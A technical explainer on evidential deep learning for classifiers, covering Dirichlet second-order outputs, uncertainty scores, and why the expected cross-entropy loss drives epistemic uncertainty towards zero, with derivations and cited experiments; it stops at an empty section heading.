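# Evidential deep learning and its expected cross-entropy loss: why epistemic uncertainty vanishes, and what regularisation does about it

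## What does an evidential classifier predict, and how is its ignorance read off?

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for estimating the uncertainty of neural networks, mostly classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class. An evidential classifier outputs a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over the possible values of those class probabilities. Users take a narrow distribution to mean that the training data support the prediction well, and a wide one to mean that the prediction is close to a guess. The methods date from 2018 and became popular because they need only one network and one pass through it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) lists applications in particle physics but also reports doubts about whether the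 width of the distribution measures what users think it does.

### Two coins

A forecaster has to give the probability of heads for two coins. The first has been tossed a thousand times and landed heads half the time, so it is almost certainly fair. The second has never been tossed. The forecaster will say 1/2 for both, but for very different reasons. The uncertainty about the first coin is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains however much data one gathers. With the second coin there is also *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about the coin and should shrink as data accumulate.

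In classification, the *label distribution* η(x), the true class probabilities for input x, replaces the coin's bias. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 0 or a 6. A classifier trained on many digits should be uncertain about the label but quite certain that 0 and 6 are about equally likely. A photograph of a shoe is an *out-of-distribution input* for this classifier, of a kind absent from the training data, and the uncertainty about it is epistemic.

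The line between the two kinds moves with the model. As Haußmann and colleagues point out, a die roll is random for any model that ignores the microscopic details of the throw and deterministic for a model that tracks them. (They make an exception for quantum randomness, which no richer model removes.)

Most classifiers end in a *softmax* layer, which takes the network's raw outputs (the *logits*, one per class), exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The correct softmax output is (1/2, 1/2) for either coin, so a reader can't tell from the output which coin it describes. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) criticise uniform predictions in general for the same ambiguity, since they can express either a lack of knowledge or perfect knowledge that the classes are equally likely.

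A softmax classifier can assign high probability to the wrong class. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1 and tested softmax and evidential versions of a small digit classifier on it. Between 60 and 100 degrees, the softmax version classified the image as a 2 with high probability. In the evidential version, the class probabilities dropped and the uncertainty rose from about 50 degrees onwards.

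### The Dirichlet distribution

With K classes, a set of class probabilities is a vector $p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$ of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For three classes these vectors fill a triangle: each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre stands for an even split. The *Dirichlet distribution* spreads probability over this triangle, or over its higher-dimensional counterpart, with the density

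$$\mathrm{Dir}(p;\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_{k}\Gamma(\alpha_k)}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k^{\alpha_k-1},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k .$$

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to all positive numbers, and the fraction in front only makes the total probability equal 1. The rest depends on the parameters $\alpha_k$, one positive number per class. The mean and variance of each class probability are

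$$\hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k)=\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}.$$

The ratios between the parameters determine the distribution's mean, and their sum S, the *total concentration*, determines how narrow it is. When every $\alpha_k$ equals 1, the density is uniform over all sets of class probabilities.

The parameters can also be interpreted as counts, which is the basis for the word "evidence". If the prior is a Dirichlet with parameters $\alpha_k$ and class k is observed $N_k$ times, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by $\prod_k p_k^{N_k}$. This adds $N_k$ to the exponent of each $p_k$, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet, with parameters $\alpha_k+N_k$. With a flat prior, where every parameter starts at 1, the updated $\alpha_k$ minus 1 is the number of times class k has been observed.

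For the coin that nobody has tossed, this gives Dir(1, 1), and for the other, Dir(501, 501). Both distributions have mean 1/2, but the standard deviation of the probability of heads is 0.29 for the first and 0.016 for the second. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, the forecast probability of heads rises to 2/3 for the first coin but only to 0.5005 for the second.

### From logits to evidence to a prediction

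Sensoy and colleagues keep most of a standard classifier but replace its softmax with a non-negative activation such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs are the *evidence* values $e_k$, and the Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_k=e_k+1$. The added 1 comes from the flat prior.

Suppose there are three classes and the last layer outputs (27, −2, −0.5) for an image. The ReLU turns this into evidence of (27, 0, 0), so α = (28, 1, 1) and S = 30. The mean of the Dirichlet gives class probabilities of 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03, and the classifier picks the first class. A softmax output would also give class probabilities, but it has no equivalent of S. For a given mean, a larger S makes the Dirichlet narrower, so α = (280, 10, 10), with S = 300, gives the same probabilities but a far narrower distribution.

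*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) instead uses an exponential, $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$ for logits $z_k$. The mean of the Dirichlet is then the softmax of the logits, so we can regard any ordinary classifier as predicting the mean of a Dirichlet of unspecified width. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but multiplies S by about 20. Ordinary training therefore does not constrain S, because its loss depends only on those probabilities.

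For a coin, the evidence is a count of observed tosses, but a network's evidence is a *pseudo-count*, a number it has learned to output. As Bengs and colleagues note, a given input typically occurs at most once in a classification dataset, so there are no repeated observations at x to count and the learner has to rely on similar inputs. Charpentier and colleagues add that nothing in the earlier designs ties the pseudo-counts to the size of the dataset. Added up over all inputs, they can far exceed the number of training examples, and they can be large for inputs unlike anything in the data.

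### Three scores for one distribution

Reading off the ignorance means boiling the Dirichlet down to one number. The simplest choice is *vacuity*,

$$u=\frac{K}{S},$$

which is 1 when there is no evidence at all and approaches 0 as evidence piles up.

*Mutual information* takes a longer route. Let $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$ be the entropy of a set of class probabilities, which is highest for an even split. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the predictions:

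$$I=H(\mathbb{E}[p])-\mathbb{E}[H(p)]=-\sum_{k}\frac{\alpha_k}{S}\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_k}{S}-\psi(\alpha_k+1)+\psi(S+1)\right),$$

where ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of ln Γ. The first term stands for total uncertainty and the second for its aleatoric part, which leaves the epistemic part as the difference. It equals the amount that one observed label would be expected to teach about p. That is the coin example again: a toss of the new coin is informative, and a toss of the old one is nearly worthless.

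*Differential entropy* is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself, $-\int \mathrm{Dir}(p;\alpha)\ln \mathrm{Dir}(p;\alpha)\,dp$. It is highest for the flat Dirichlet. Because it can be negative, its values are useful mainly for comparison.

The table gives all three for three Dirichlets over three classes, with natural logarithms throughout.

| α | Mean prediction | Vacuity | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
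|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| (10, 10, 10) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.1 | 0.033 | −2.27 |
| (28, 1, 1) | (0.93, 0.03, 0.03) | 0.1 | 0.028 | −4.80 |

The top two rows are the two coins with a third side added. Their predictions are identical, but every score differs between them. The bottom two rows have the same vacuity but very different predictions, one an even split and the other a confident choice of the first class. Vacuity depends only on S and the number of classes, not on how the evidence is divided among them, so it has to be read alongside the mean. Forty units of evidence leave a vacuity of 0.07 with three classes and 0.2 with ten.

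Mutual information also barely distinguishes the bottom two rows, because it is nearly proportional to vacuity when S is large. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* that it is then approximately (K − 1)/(2S), which is 0.033 here. Differential entropy does distinguish the two rows, because it falls when the mean moves towards a corner as well as when the distribution narrows. Malinin and Gales therefore describe it as also capturing some aleatoric uncertainty.

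The scores can even move in opposite directions. An exponential output layer can produce parameters below 1, which concentrate the density in the corners of the triangle, as if one class were almost certain but which one were unknown. At α = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), mutual information rises to 0.84 while differential entropy drops to −13.0, and vacuity is 10, above its normal maximum of 1.

The choice of uncertainty score can matter a great deal. Malinin and Gales trained a network on digits with heavy noise added, then tested it on digits mixed with characters from other alphabets. They measured how often an unfamiliar character scored as more uncertain than a digit. Differential entropy got 99.8% and mutual information, computed from the same network, got 22.3%, where chance is 50%. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning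 Methods?*, find no consensus in the literature on which score to use.

### Where the method came from

Evidential networks borrow their vocabulary from *subjective logic*, which Jøsang built on elements of Dempster–Shafer theory in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. Dempster–Shafer theory generalises Bayesian probability by allowing belief to be assigned to a whole set of possibilities at once, so "it could be any of these" is a legitimate state of belief. An opinion in subjective logic gives each class a belief mass and leaves the remainder as an uncertainty mass, so that they all sum to 1. Sensoy and colleagues set the belief in class k to $e_k/S$ and the uncertainty mass to K/S. For the image above, that means a belief of 0.9 in the first class, 0 in the other two, and an uncertainty mass of 0.1. The name "vacuity" also comes from subjective logic. Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*,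 describes the uncertainty mass as "vacuity of evidence".

Malinin and Gales proposed a Dirichlet output a few months before Sensoy and colleagues, with a different aim. They wanted one network to imitate the scatter of predictions that a Bayesian method produces, and they described the shapes it should output: a sharp peak in a corner for a clear case, a sharp peak in the centre where classes overlap, and a flat distribution for an unfamiliar input. They called the spread of the Dirichlet *distributional* uncertainty and kept it separate from uncertainty about the network's weights. Much of the later literature treats this spread as epistemic uncertainty.

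Charpentier and colleagues then treated the pseudo-counts more literally as counts, deriving them from the estimated density of training data around the input. Their training objective contains the expected cross-entropy, which is the log loss averaged over class probabilities drawn from the predicted Dirichlet. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, survey the whole family under the name "evidential deep learning", which Sensoy and colleagues had given their own method.

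All of these papers were motivated by how much computation the alternatives require. A *Bayesian neural network* keeps a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of all plausible weight settings. No one can compute that average exactly for a large network, so practitioners estimate it by sampling. An *ensemble* trains several networks separately and takes their disagreement as the epistemic uncertainty. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs one network many times with random units switched off. Each method multiplies the computation needed for training or for every prediction. A Dirichlet network runs only once per prediction, and its uncertainty scores can be computed in closed form.

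Ulmer and colleagues illustrate the difference on the Iris dataset, which holds measurements of three species of flower. They compared an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout runs and a single Dirichlet network. For a test point far from all the data, the ensemble and the dropout runs still gave two of the species more probability than the third, while the Dirichlet network gave all three almost equal probability. This is one hand-picked point in a toy problem, but it shows the behaviour people hoped for from Dirichlet networks.

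The saving may come with some loss of accuracy. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) reports that networks of this type predict about as well as a single ordinary network, which is typically worse than an ensemble. In the first results from Sensoy and colleagues, however, the evidential network matched an ensemble at 99.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and reached 83% on five classes of small photographs, compared with the ensemble's 79%.

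### What a faithful measure should do

If the spread of the Dirichlet measures epistemic uncertainty, it should shrink as the model learns from more data. Bengs and colleagues turn this into two minimum requirements for a method that learns from N observed labels. As N grows, the expected uncertainty must never rise, and it must fall at some point. As N goes to infinity, the second-order distribution must converge to a *point mass*, a distribution with all its probability on one value, located at the true label distribution.

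Counting observations satisfies both conditions. From a flat prior, N observations bring the total concentration to K + N, so vacuity is K/(K + N). For a coin (K = 2), vacuity is 1 before the first toss, about 0.17 after ten tosses and about 0.002 after a thousand, while the mean approaches the coin's true bias.

Neither requirement determines how large the uncertainty should be at a given N. Bengs and colleagues doubt that a correct value exists, because epistemic uncertainty is a property of the learner, not of the data source. It depends on prior knowledge and modelling assumptions, and a more flexible model has more of it on the same data. Reasonable methods can therefore disagree about the numbers, but it is much harder to justify a method whose uncertainty does not depend on the amount of data.

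The counting rule guarantees the right behaviour for a coin, but a network has no such rule, so its evidence is whatever training makes it. Ulmer and colleagues caution that the shapes Malinin and Gales drew are idealised, and that the usual training by loss minimisation does not push a Dirichlet network towards them.

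## Why does minimising the expected cross-entropy drive epistemic uncertainty to zero?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a *loss*, which measures how badly the outputs fit the observed labels. Many evidential classifiers use the expected cross-entropy as their loss. For a fixed mean prediction, this loss falls as the Dirichlet narrows and is lowest at a point mass, where epistemic uncertainty is zero. This follows from Jensen's inequality and holds whether the training set has ten labels or ten million. The loss favours narrowing so weakly, however, that many training runs end before the collapse becomes noticeable.

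### Three losses for one label

Suppose the network outputs α for an input with observed label y. An ordinary classifier's log loss is $-\ln p_y$, which grows as the predicted probability of the observed class falls. Here α defines a distribution over p, so the designer has to choose how to score that distribution against one label. Sensoy and colleagues gave three options.

The *log loss of the mean* averages the distribution first and then takes the logarithm:

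$$-\ln\frac{\alpha_y}{S}=\ln S-\ln\alpha_y .$$

The *expected cross-entropy* takes the logarithm first and averages afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}[-\ln p_y]=\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_y).$$

The digamma function ψ enters through the Dirichlet's normalising constant. Because the density integrates to 1,

$$\int\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k-1}\,dp=\frac{\prod_k\Gamma(\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(S)} .$$

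We take the logarithm of both sides and differentiate with respect to $\alpha_y$. On the left, differentiating $p_y^{\alpha_y-1}$ produces a factor of $\ln p_y$, so the result is the average of $\ln p_y$ under the Dirichlet. On the right, ψ is the derivative of ln Γ, so the result is $\psi(\alpha_y)-\psi(S)$. Changing the sign gives the loss.

The function ψ is approximately a logarithm with a small correction, $\psi(x)\approx\ln x-\frac{1}{2x}$. It also satisfies $\psi(x+1)=\psi(x)+\frac1x$, so when the parameters are whole numbers, the expected cross-entropy is a sum of fractions, $\frac{1}{\alpha_y}+\frac{1}{\alpha_y+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{S-1}$. For α = (28, 1, 1) and a label in the first class, the loss is 1/28 + 1/29 ≈ 0.07.

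The *expected squared error* compares p with a target vector that has $y_k=1$ for the observed class and 0 elsewhere. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k(y_k-p_k)^2\Big]=\sum_k(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}.$$

The table applies all three losses to two Dirichlets with the same mean, (0.93, 0.03, 0.03), and a tenfold difference in total concentration.

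| α | Observed class | Log loss of the mean | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (28, 1, 1) | first | 0.0690 | 0.0702 | 0.0108 |
| (280, 10, 10) | first | 0.0690 | 0.0691 | 0.0071 |
| (28, 1, 1) | second | 3.401 | 3.962 | 1.811 |
| (280, 10, 10) | second | 3.401 | 3.450 | 1.807 |

The log loss of the mean is the same for both Dirichlets, but the other two losses are lower for the narrow one, even when the observed class is one that the network considered improbable. Under those two losses, narrowing a Dirichlet around a fixed mean reduces the loss whatever the label is, so no observed label can correct excessive evidence unless the mean changes. Labels can correct ordinary overconfidence, because a classifier that gives a class 99% instead of 90% incurs a larger loss whenever another class occurs.

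Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error for their classifier because both logarithmic losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results. They left the theoretical explanation to later work. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, still trains its evidential classifier with the squared error. The expected cross-entropy later spread under the name *uncertain cross-entropy* (UCE). Ulmer and colleagues credit this loss to Biloš and colleagues (2019) and to Charpentier and colleagues.

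### The proof

*Jensen's inequality* states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards, as that of −ln does. If p_y is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, for example, the average log loss is 0.916, while the log loss of the average, 0.5, is only 0.693. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p_y]\;\ge\;-\ln\mathbb{E}[p_y]=-\ln\hat p_y ,$$

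and the two sides are equal only if p_y does not vary at all. So replacing a Dirichlet with a point mass at its mean leaves the prediction unchanged and always lowers the loss.

Bengs and colleagues interpret the expected cross-entropy as the average score of a forecaster who draws class probabilities at random from their own second-order distribution and announces the result. They point out that the forecaster would score better by announcing the distribution's mean. Random guessing also scores worse than a fixed guess. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who guesses heads on a random 70% of tosses is wrong 42% of the time, while someone who always guesses heads is wrong 30% of the time. A loss that averages over guesses drawn from the forecast therefore rewards forecasting heads with certainty, even though the correct probability is 70%.

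Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the pull but not its size. For that, split the loss into the log loss of the mean and a remainder, which we can call the gap:

$$\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_y)=\underbrace{\ln S-\ln\alpha_y}_{\text{log loss of the mean}}+\underbrace{\big[\ln\alpha_y-\psi(\alpha_y)\big]-\big[\ln S-\psi(S)\big]}_{\text{gap}} .$$

Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) use the same exact split in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*. The difference ln x − ψ(x) decreases towards zero as x grows, and $\alpha_y$ is smaller than S, so the gap is positive. The gap also falls steadily as S rises with the mean held fixed. Its derivative with respect to S is $\big(S\psi'(S)-\alpha_y\psi'(\alpha_y)\big)/S$, which is negative because $x\psi'(x)$ decreases in x.

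The approximation ln x − ψ(x) ≈ 1/(2x) turns the gap for a single label into about $\frac{1}{2\alpha_y}-\frac{1}{2S}$. Now suppose that labels follow the label distribution η and that the network's mean prediction is correct, so that α = Sη. Class k occurs with probability $\eta_k$ and contributes $\eta_k\cdot\frac{1}{2S\eta_k}=\frac{1}{2S}$ to the average, however common or rare it is. Adding up the K classes gives

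$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\eta}\big[\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_y)\big]\approx H(\eta)+\frac{K-1}{2S}.$$

The entropy H(η) is the part of the loss that comes from randomness in the labels, so no classifier can avoid it. The other term depends only on the number of classes and S, and raising S always lowers it. The approximation is good when every $\alpha_k$ is well above 1. At (280, 10, 10), it gives a gap of 0.0033, compared with the exact value of 0.0034. At (28, 1, 1), where two parameters are small, it gives 0.033, compared with the exact value of 0.038.

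For the expected squared error the corresponding average is

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{S+1}\Big)\sum_k\eta_k(1-\eta_k),$$

which also falls as S rises. The pull is proportional to the randomness of the label, so it is strong for ambiguous inputs and nearly absent for clear ones. Sensoy and colleagues wrote that their loss tends to shrink the variance only when the added evidence improves the fit. Their propositions cover evidence added to or removed from a single class, which moves the mean. If evidence grows for all classes in proportion, the fit stays exactly the same and the loss still falls.

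### What the gap measures

The extra term in the loss is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q_k\ln(q_k/p_k)$, is the additional log loss from predicting $p$ when labels follow $q$. If labels follow the predicted mean $\hat p$, the extra term averages to $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)]$, the average divergence from the mean to a random draw $p$. Mutual information is the same average with the arguments swapped, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)]$.

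Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, call the average gap *reverse mutual information*. They prove that it and mutual information add up to the average divergence between two independent draws, which is a natural measure of how much the plausible predictions disagree. For a Dirichlet, the identity ψ(x+1) = ψ(x) + 1/x makes the sum very simple:

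$$\text{gap}+\text{mutual information}=\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{S}\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_k}-\frac1S\Big)=\frac{K-1}{S}.$$

This is exact for any α and equals the vacuity K/S up to a constant factor. At high concentration, the gap and the mutual information each make up about half of it. Minimising the expected cross-entropy therefore minimises the sum of the unavoidable entropy, any error in the mean, and the gap, which for a well-supported prediction nearly equals the mutual information that users later read as the model's ignorance.

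Researchers who work with ensembles use the relation in the other direction. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) trains a single Dirichlet network to imitate a whole ensemble. For each input, the target concentration S is (K − 1) divided by twice the gap between the ensemble's average prediction and its members, so strong disagreement gives a small S. The method then adds 1 to every target parameter to make training more stable. It aims to preserve the ensemble's disagreement, whereas the expected cross-entropy penalises it.

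### Ten tosses and a million

A fair coin is a simple example. Setting α = (c, c) gives a mean of 1/2 and S = 2c, and the table lists the average losses as c increases.

| c | Expected cross-entropy | Log loss of the mean | Gap | Mutual information | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.193 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.693 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.746 | 0.693 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.545 |
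| 50 | 0.698 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| limit | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Increasing c always lowers the expected cross-entropy, which approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.693 but never reaches it. Bengs and colleagues point out that no Dirichlet therefore minimises this loss.

The number of tosses plays no part in this. If a fraction f of the observed tosses landed heads, the average training loss is

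$$\psi(S)-f\,\psi(\alpha_{\text{heads}})-(1-f)\,\psi(\alpha_{\text{tails}}),$$

in which N does not appear. Five heads in ten tosses and 500,000 heads in a million give exactly the same function of α, and so the same optimum, a point mass at 1/2. Seven heads in ten give a point mass at 0.7, as if the forecaster had established the coin's bias beyond doubt.

Bayes' rule distinguishes between these datasets. Starting from a flat prior, ten tosses with five heads give Dir(6, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.14 for the probability of heads, while a million tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails give a standard deviation of 0.0005. But the expected cross-entropy of Dir(6, 6) on those ten tosses is 0.737, and a network that started from this Bayesian posterior would lower its loss by moving away from it. Bengs and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the missing prior, since a Bayesian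 posterior combines the prior with the likelihood and the expected loss contains only the likelihood.

An even shorter argument works for the coin. For a fixed set of tosses, every candidate bias p has some average log loss, and the expected cross-entropy is the average of those losses over the second-order distribution. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so the best second-order distribution puts all its probability on the bias with the smallest loss, which is the observed frequency. This argument does not use convexity, so changing the shape of the loss would not help. Bengs and colleagues consider concave losses, which curve downwards and are used by some researchers for robustness, and find that they lead to a point mass at a corner, where the forecaster would be certain that the coin always lands heads, even after seeing tails.

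### One label per input

A photograph usually comes with a single label, so, like a coin tossed once, it has an observed frequency of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. A network flexible enough to memorise its training set can fit each photograph separately. The optimum for each is then a point mass in the labelled class's corner of the triangle of class probabilities.

For two classes and α = (a, 1), where the first class is the observed one, the expected cross-entropy is ψ(a + 1) − ψ(a) = 1/a, which approaches zero as the evidence grows without limit. In that limit, the Dirichlet has no spread and its mean gives the observed class a probability of 1, so the classifier would lose both its epistemic and its aleatoric uncertainty. For example, it would predict 0 with certainty for a digit that could be a 0 or a 6.

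In this case most of the pull towards larger a comes from fitting the label, since the log loss of the mean, ln(1 + 1/a), is almost as large as the expected cross-entropy, 1/a. The squared error, 4/((a + 1)(a + 2)), gets close to zero much sooner. It drops to 0.01 at a ≈ 18.5, while the expected cross-entropy reaches that value only at a = 100. At a = 100 the slope of the squared error is less than a tenth of that of the cross-entropy. This may be why Sensoy and colleagues saw higher belief masses with the logarithmic losses, though the squared error also has its minimum at infinite evidence.

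Most networks memorise some training labels and pool others. Where nearby inputs carry conflicting labels and the network does not memorise them, it predicts a point mass at the local class frequencies. Where it memorises, it predicts a point mass at the corner of the probability simplex for the observed label. In both cases, no epistemic uncertainty remains on the training inputs.

### How general is the result?

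Bengs and colleagues prove their Theorem 1 for repeated observations of a single label distribution, the coin setting. The second-order distribution can have any shape and does not have to be a Dirichlet. The only assumption is that the ordinary loss satisfies Jensen's inequality, as the log loss and the squared error both do. They conclude that the expected loss violates the first of their two minimum requirements, that uncertainty must fall at some point as observations accumulate. The minimiser is a point mass at every sample size, so its uncertainty starts at zero and has nowhere to fall. (The log loss does meet the other requirement, convergence to the true label distribution, because the observed frequency converges to it.)

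They checked this numerically with the squared error. For a fair coin and for one that lands heads 5% of the time, they generated datasets of 10 to 100,000 tosses and searched for the best mixture of two Dirichlets for each. They measured the entropy of the optimum on a grid where a point mass has entropy 0 and a uniform distribution 9.97. Averaged over ten repetitions, the entropy was 0.000 at every sample size.

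Jürgens and colleagues extend the result to networks that map inputs to second-order distributions, and to regression and counts. Their Theorem 3.3 assumes that the ordinary loss is convex in the predicted probabilities and that the network is a *universal approximator*, meaning that some setting of its weights comes as close as desired to any mapping from inputs to second-order distributions. Under these assumptions, weights that give a point mass for every training input minimise the expected loss. The theorem does not rule out other minimisers, but with the log loss Jensen's inequality is strict, so any spread gives a higher expected loss than a point mass at the same mean.

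Epistemic uncertainty can vanish even in a network that is not a universal approximator, if its output layer is exponential. Adding the same positive constant to every logit then raises S without changing the class probabilities. Increasing all the output biases equally is enough to do this for every input, and the loss then falls on every training example, whatever its label.

### Why practitioners may not notice

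Jürgens and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to see whether the collapse happens in practice. They used a problem with two classes and a single input x between 0 and 0.5. The probability of one class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, so the labels were noisy. After 5,000 passes through the data (*epochs*), the networks trained with the expected cross-entropy produced very narrow distributions around their mean predictions.

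In a longer test, models were trained on one dataset of 1,000 examples from 40 random initialisations for up to 15,000 epochs. The predicted Dirichlet parameters, averaged over the inputs, were still growing at the end, and training had not converged, as expected for a loss whose minimum lies at infinity. Adding an entropy penalty made the parameters grow much more slowly.

The approach to infinity is slow because the pull weakens as S grows. The slope of the term (K − 1)/(2S) is

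$$-\frac{K-1}{2S^2}.$$

With ten classes, increasing S by 1 lowers the loss by about 0.00045 at S = 100 and by about 0.0000045 at S = 1,000. For the fair coin at c = 50, increasing c further can lower the loss by only 0.005, which is less than 1% of its value. The loss varies far more than that from one batch of training data to another.

In an idealised calculation where gradient descent acts directly on S and S is already large, S would grow with the cube root of training time, so training ten times as long would only roughly double it. If the output layer were exponential and all logits shifted by the same amount, S would instead grow in proportion to training time. Optimisers such as Adam, which Jürgens and colleagues used, rescale their steps when gradients become small, so S can grow faster than either calculation suggests.

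Practitioners usually stop training when the loss on held-out data no longer improves noticeably. This practice, called *early stopping*, leaves S finite, and the resulting vacuity can look reasonable. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) predict which search results users will click on. They credit early stopping, together with an entropy penalty, with preventing their distributions from collapsing.

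But S then depends partly on how long the network trained, so two researchers who stop after 100 and 200 epochs could report the same accuracy and different epistemic uncertainty. A larger dataset can also lower the reported uncertainty simply by lengthening training. At a fixed number of epochs and batch size, a dataset ten times as large means ten times as many weight updates, which push S further up. The reported uncertainty would then fall as the dataset grows, as epistemic uncertainty should, even though the loss has the same optimum for both datasets.

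### Would the log loss of the mean be better?

Dropping the gap and training with ln S − ln α_y alone removes the pull towards a point mass, but leaves the spread undetermined. Every Dirichlet with the same mean has the same loss, so Dir(1, 1) and Dir(501, 501) describe a fair coin equally well, regardless of how many tosses have been observed.

Jürgens and colleagues show in the Dirichlet case of Theorem 3.2 that many parameter vectors α lead to the same class probabilities, and that a Dirichlet network can predict exactly the same set of class probabilities as an ordinary classifier. The loss therefore has no unique minimiser, and the extra parameter does not improve the fit. They compare this to multiclass logistic regression, where subtracting the same vector from every class's weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Statisticians usually remove that redundancy by fixing one class's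 weights at zero. A similar constraint here would fix the epistemic uncertainty at a level chosen in advance, because the redundant direction controls S.

In their 40 runs on the same dataset, which differed only in random initialisation, the networks trained with the log loss of the mean ended with widely varying Dirichlet parameters. The spread of the Dirichlet therefore depended largely on the starting weights.

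The spread is less arbitrary when the output layer uses $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, because no parameter can then fall below 1. Confident predictions therefore require a lot of evidence. For example, to give one of ten classes a probability of 0.99, with the rest shared equally, the network needs S of at least 900. But S has no upper limit, and for an even split it can be anything from 10 upwards.

The loss is flat only because it scores each label separately. Suppose instead that the loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability of *all* the labels together, and that two tosses of one coin gave a head and a tail. The average probability of that sequence is

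$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]=\hat p(1-\hat p)-\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

which is highest when the mean is 1/2 and the variance is zero. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis prove the general version for their click model, in which many clicks share the same unknown probabilities. The average likelihood of the data cannot exceed the likelihood under the single best setting of those probabilities, and ever narrower distributions around that setting approach it. Scoring the labels jointly therefore brings the point mass back.

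Hayta and colleagues nevertheless recommend losses evaluated at the mean, which they call *plug-in losses*, because these are simpler to implement and analyse. They prove that for sufficiently smooth losses, including the squared error, the plug-in loss differs from the expected loss by a term of order 1/S. The log loss needs a separate argument because its slope becomes infinite as p_y approaches zero. If the observed class's mean probability is at least δ, the difference is at most (1 + 1/δ)/S. So the two losses are nearly equal when the evidence is large.

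The expected cross-entropy and the log loss of the mean are nearly equal, but their small difference is the only part of the expected cross-entropy that depends on S separately from the mean. For a fair coin at S = 100, the losses differ by just 0.005. Minimising the expected cross-entropy still drives S towards infinity, whereas the log loss of the mean does not favour any value of S. Hayta and colleagues acknowledge that plug-in losses do not determine the concentration, which remains a separate degree of freedom.

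Their experiments also suggest that the pull on S can cause harm in practice. They trained classifiers to recognise 30 spoken words in short audio clips, with five runs per method. They withheld the clips with the highest uncertainty until 99.9% of the remaining predictions were correct, then measured the share of all test clips that were both accepted and correctly classified. A better uncertainty score lets the classifier keep more clips. None of the three methods below used a penalty on the Dirichlet.

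| Training loss and output layer | Accuracy on all clips | Kept and correct, using the entropy of the mean | Kept and correct, using vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy, α = e + 1 | 96.7% | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Log loss of the mean, α = e + 1 | 96.8% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary softmax classifier | 97.2% | 88.4% | 62.0% |

With the same output layer, changing from the expected cross-entropy to the log loss of the mean raised the result for vacuity from 47.1% to 83.6% and left the accuracy almost unchanged. The difference is larger than the variation between runs, which was considerable (two standard deviations were 15.6 and 6.6 points). This is probably because, with the log loss of the mean, evidence grows mainly where it is needed to make one class probable. Vacuity then ranks the clips almost exactly as the entropy of the mean does, which would explain the identical scores.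 The expected cross-entropy also rewards adding evidence to all classes at once, including for ambiguous clips, which makes S a weaker indicator of which predictions are likely to be wrong.

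## What does an entropy penalty make the network learn instead?

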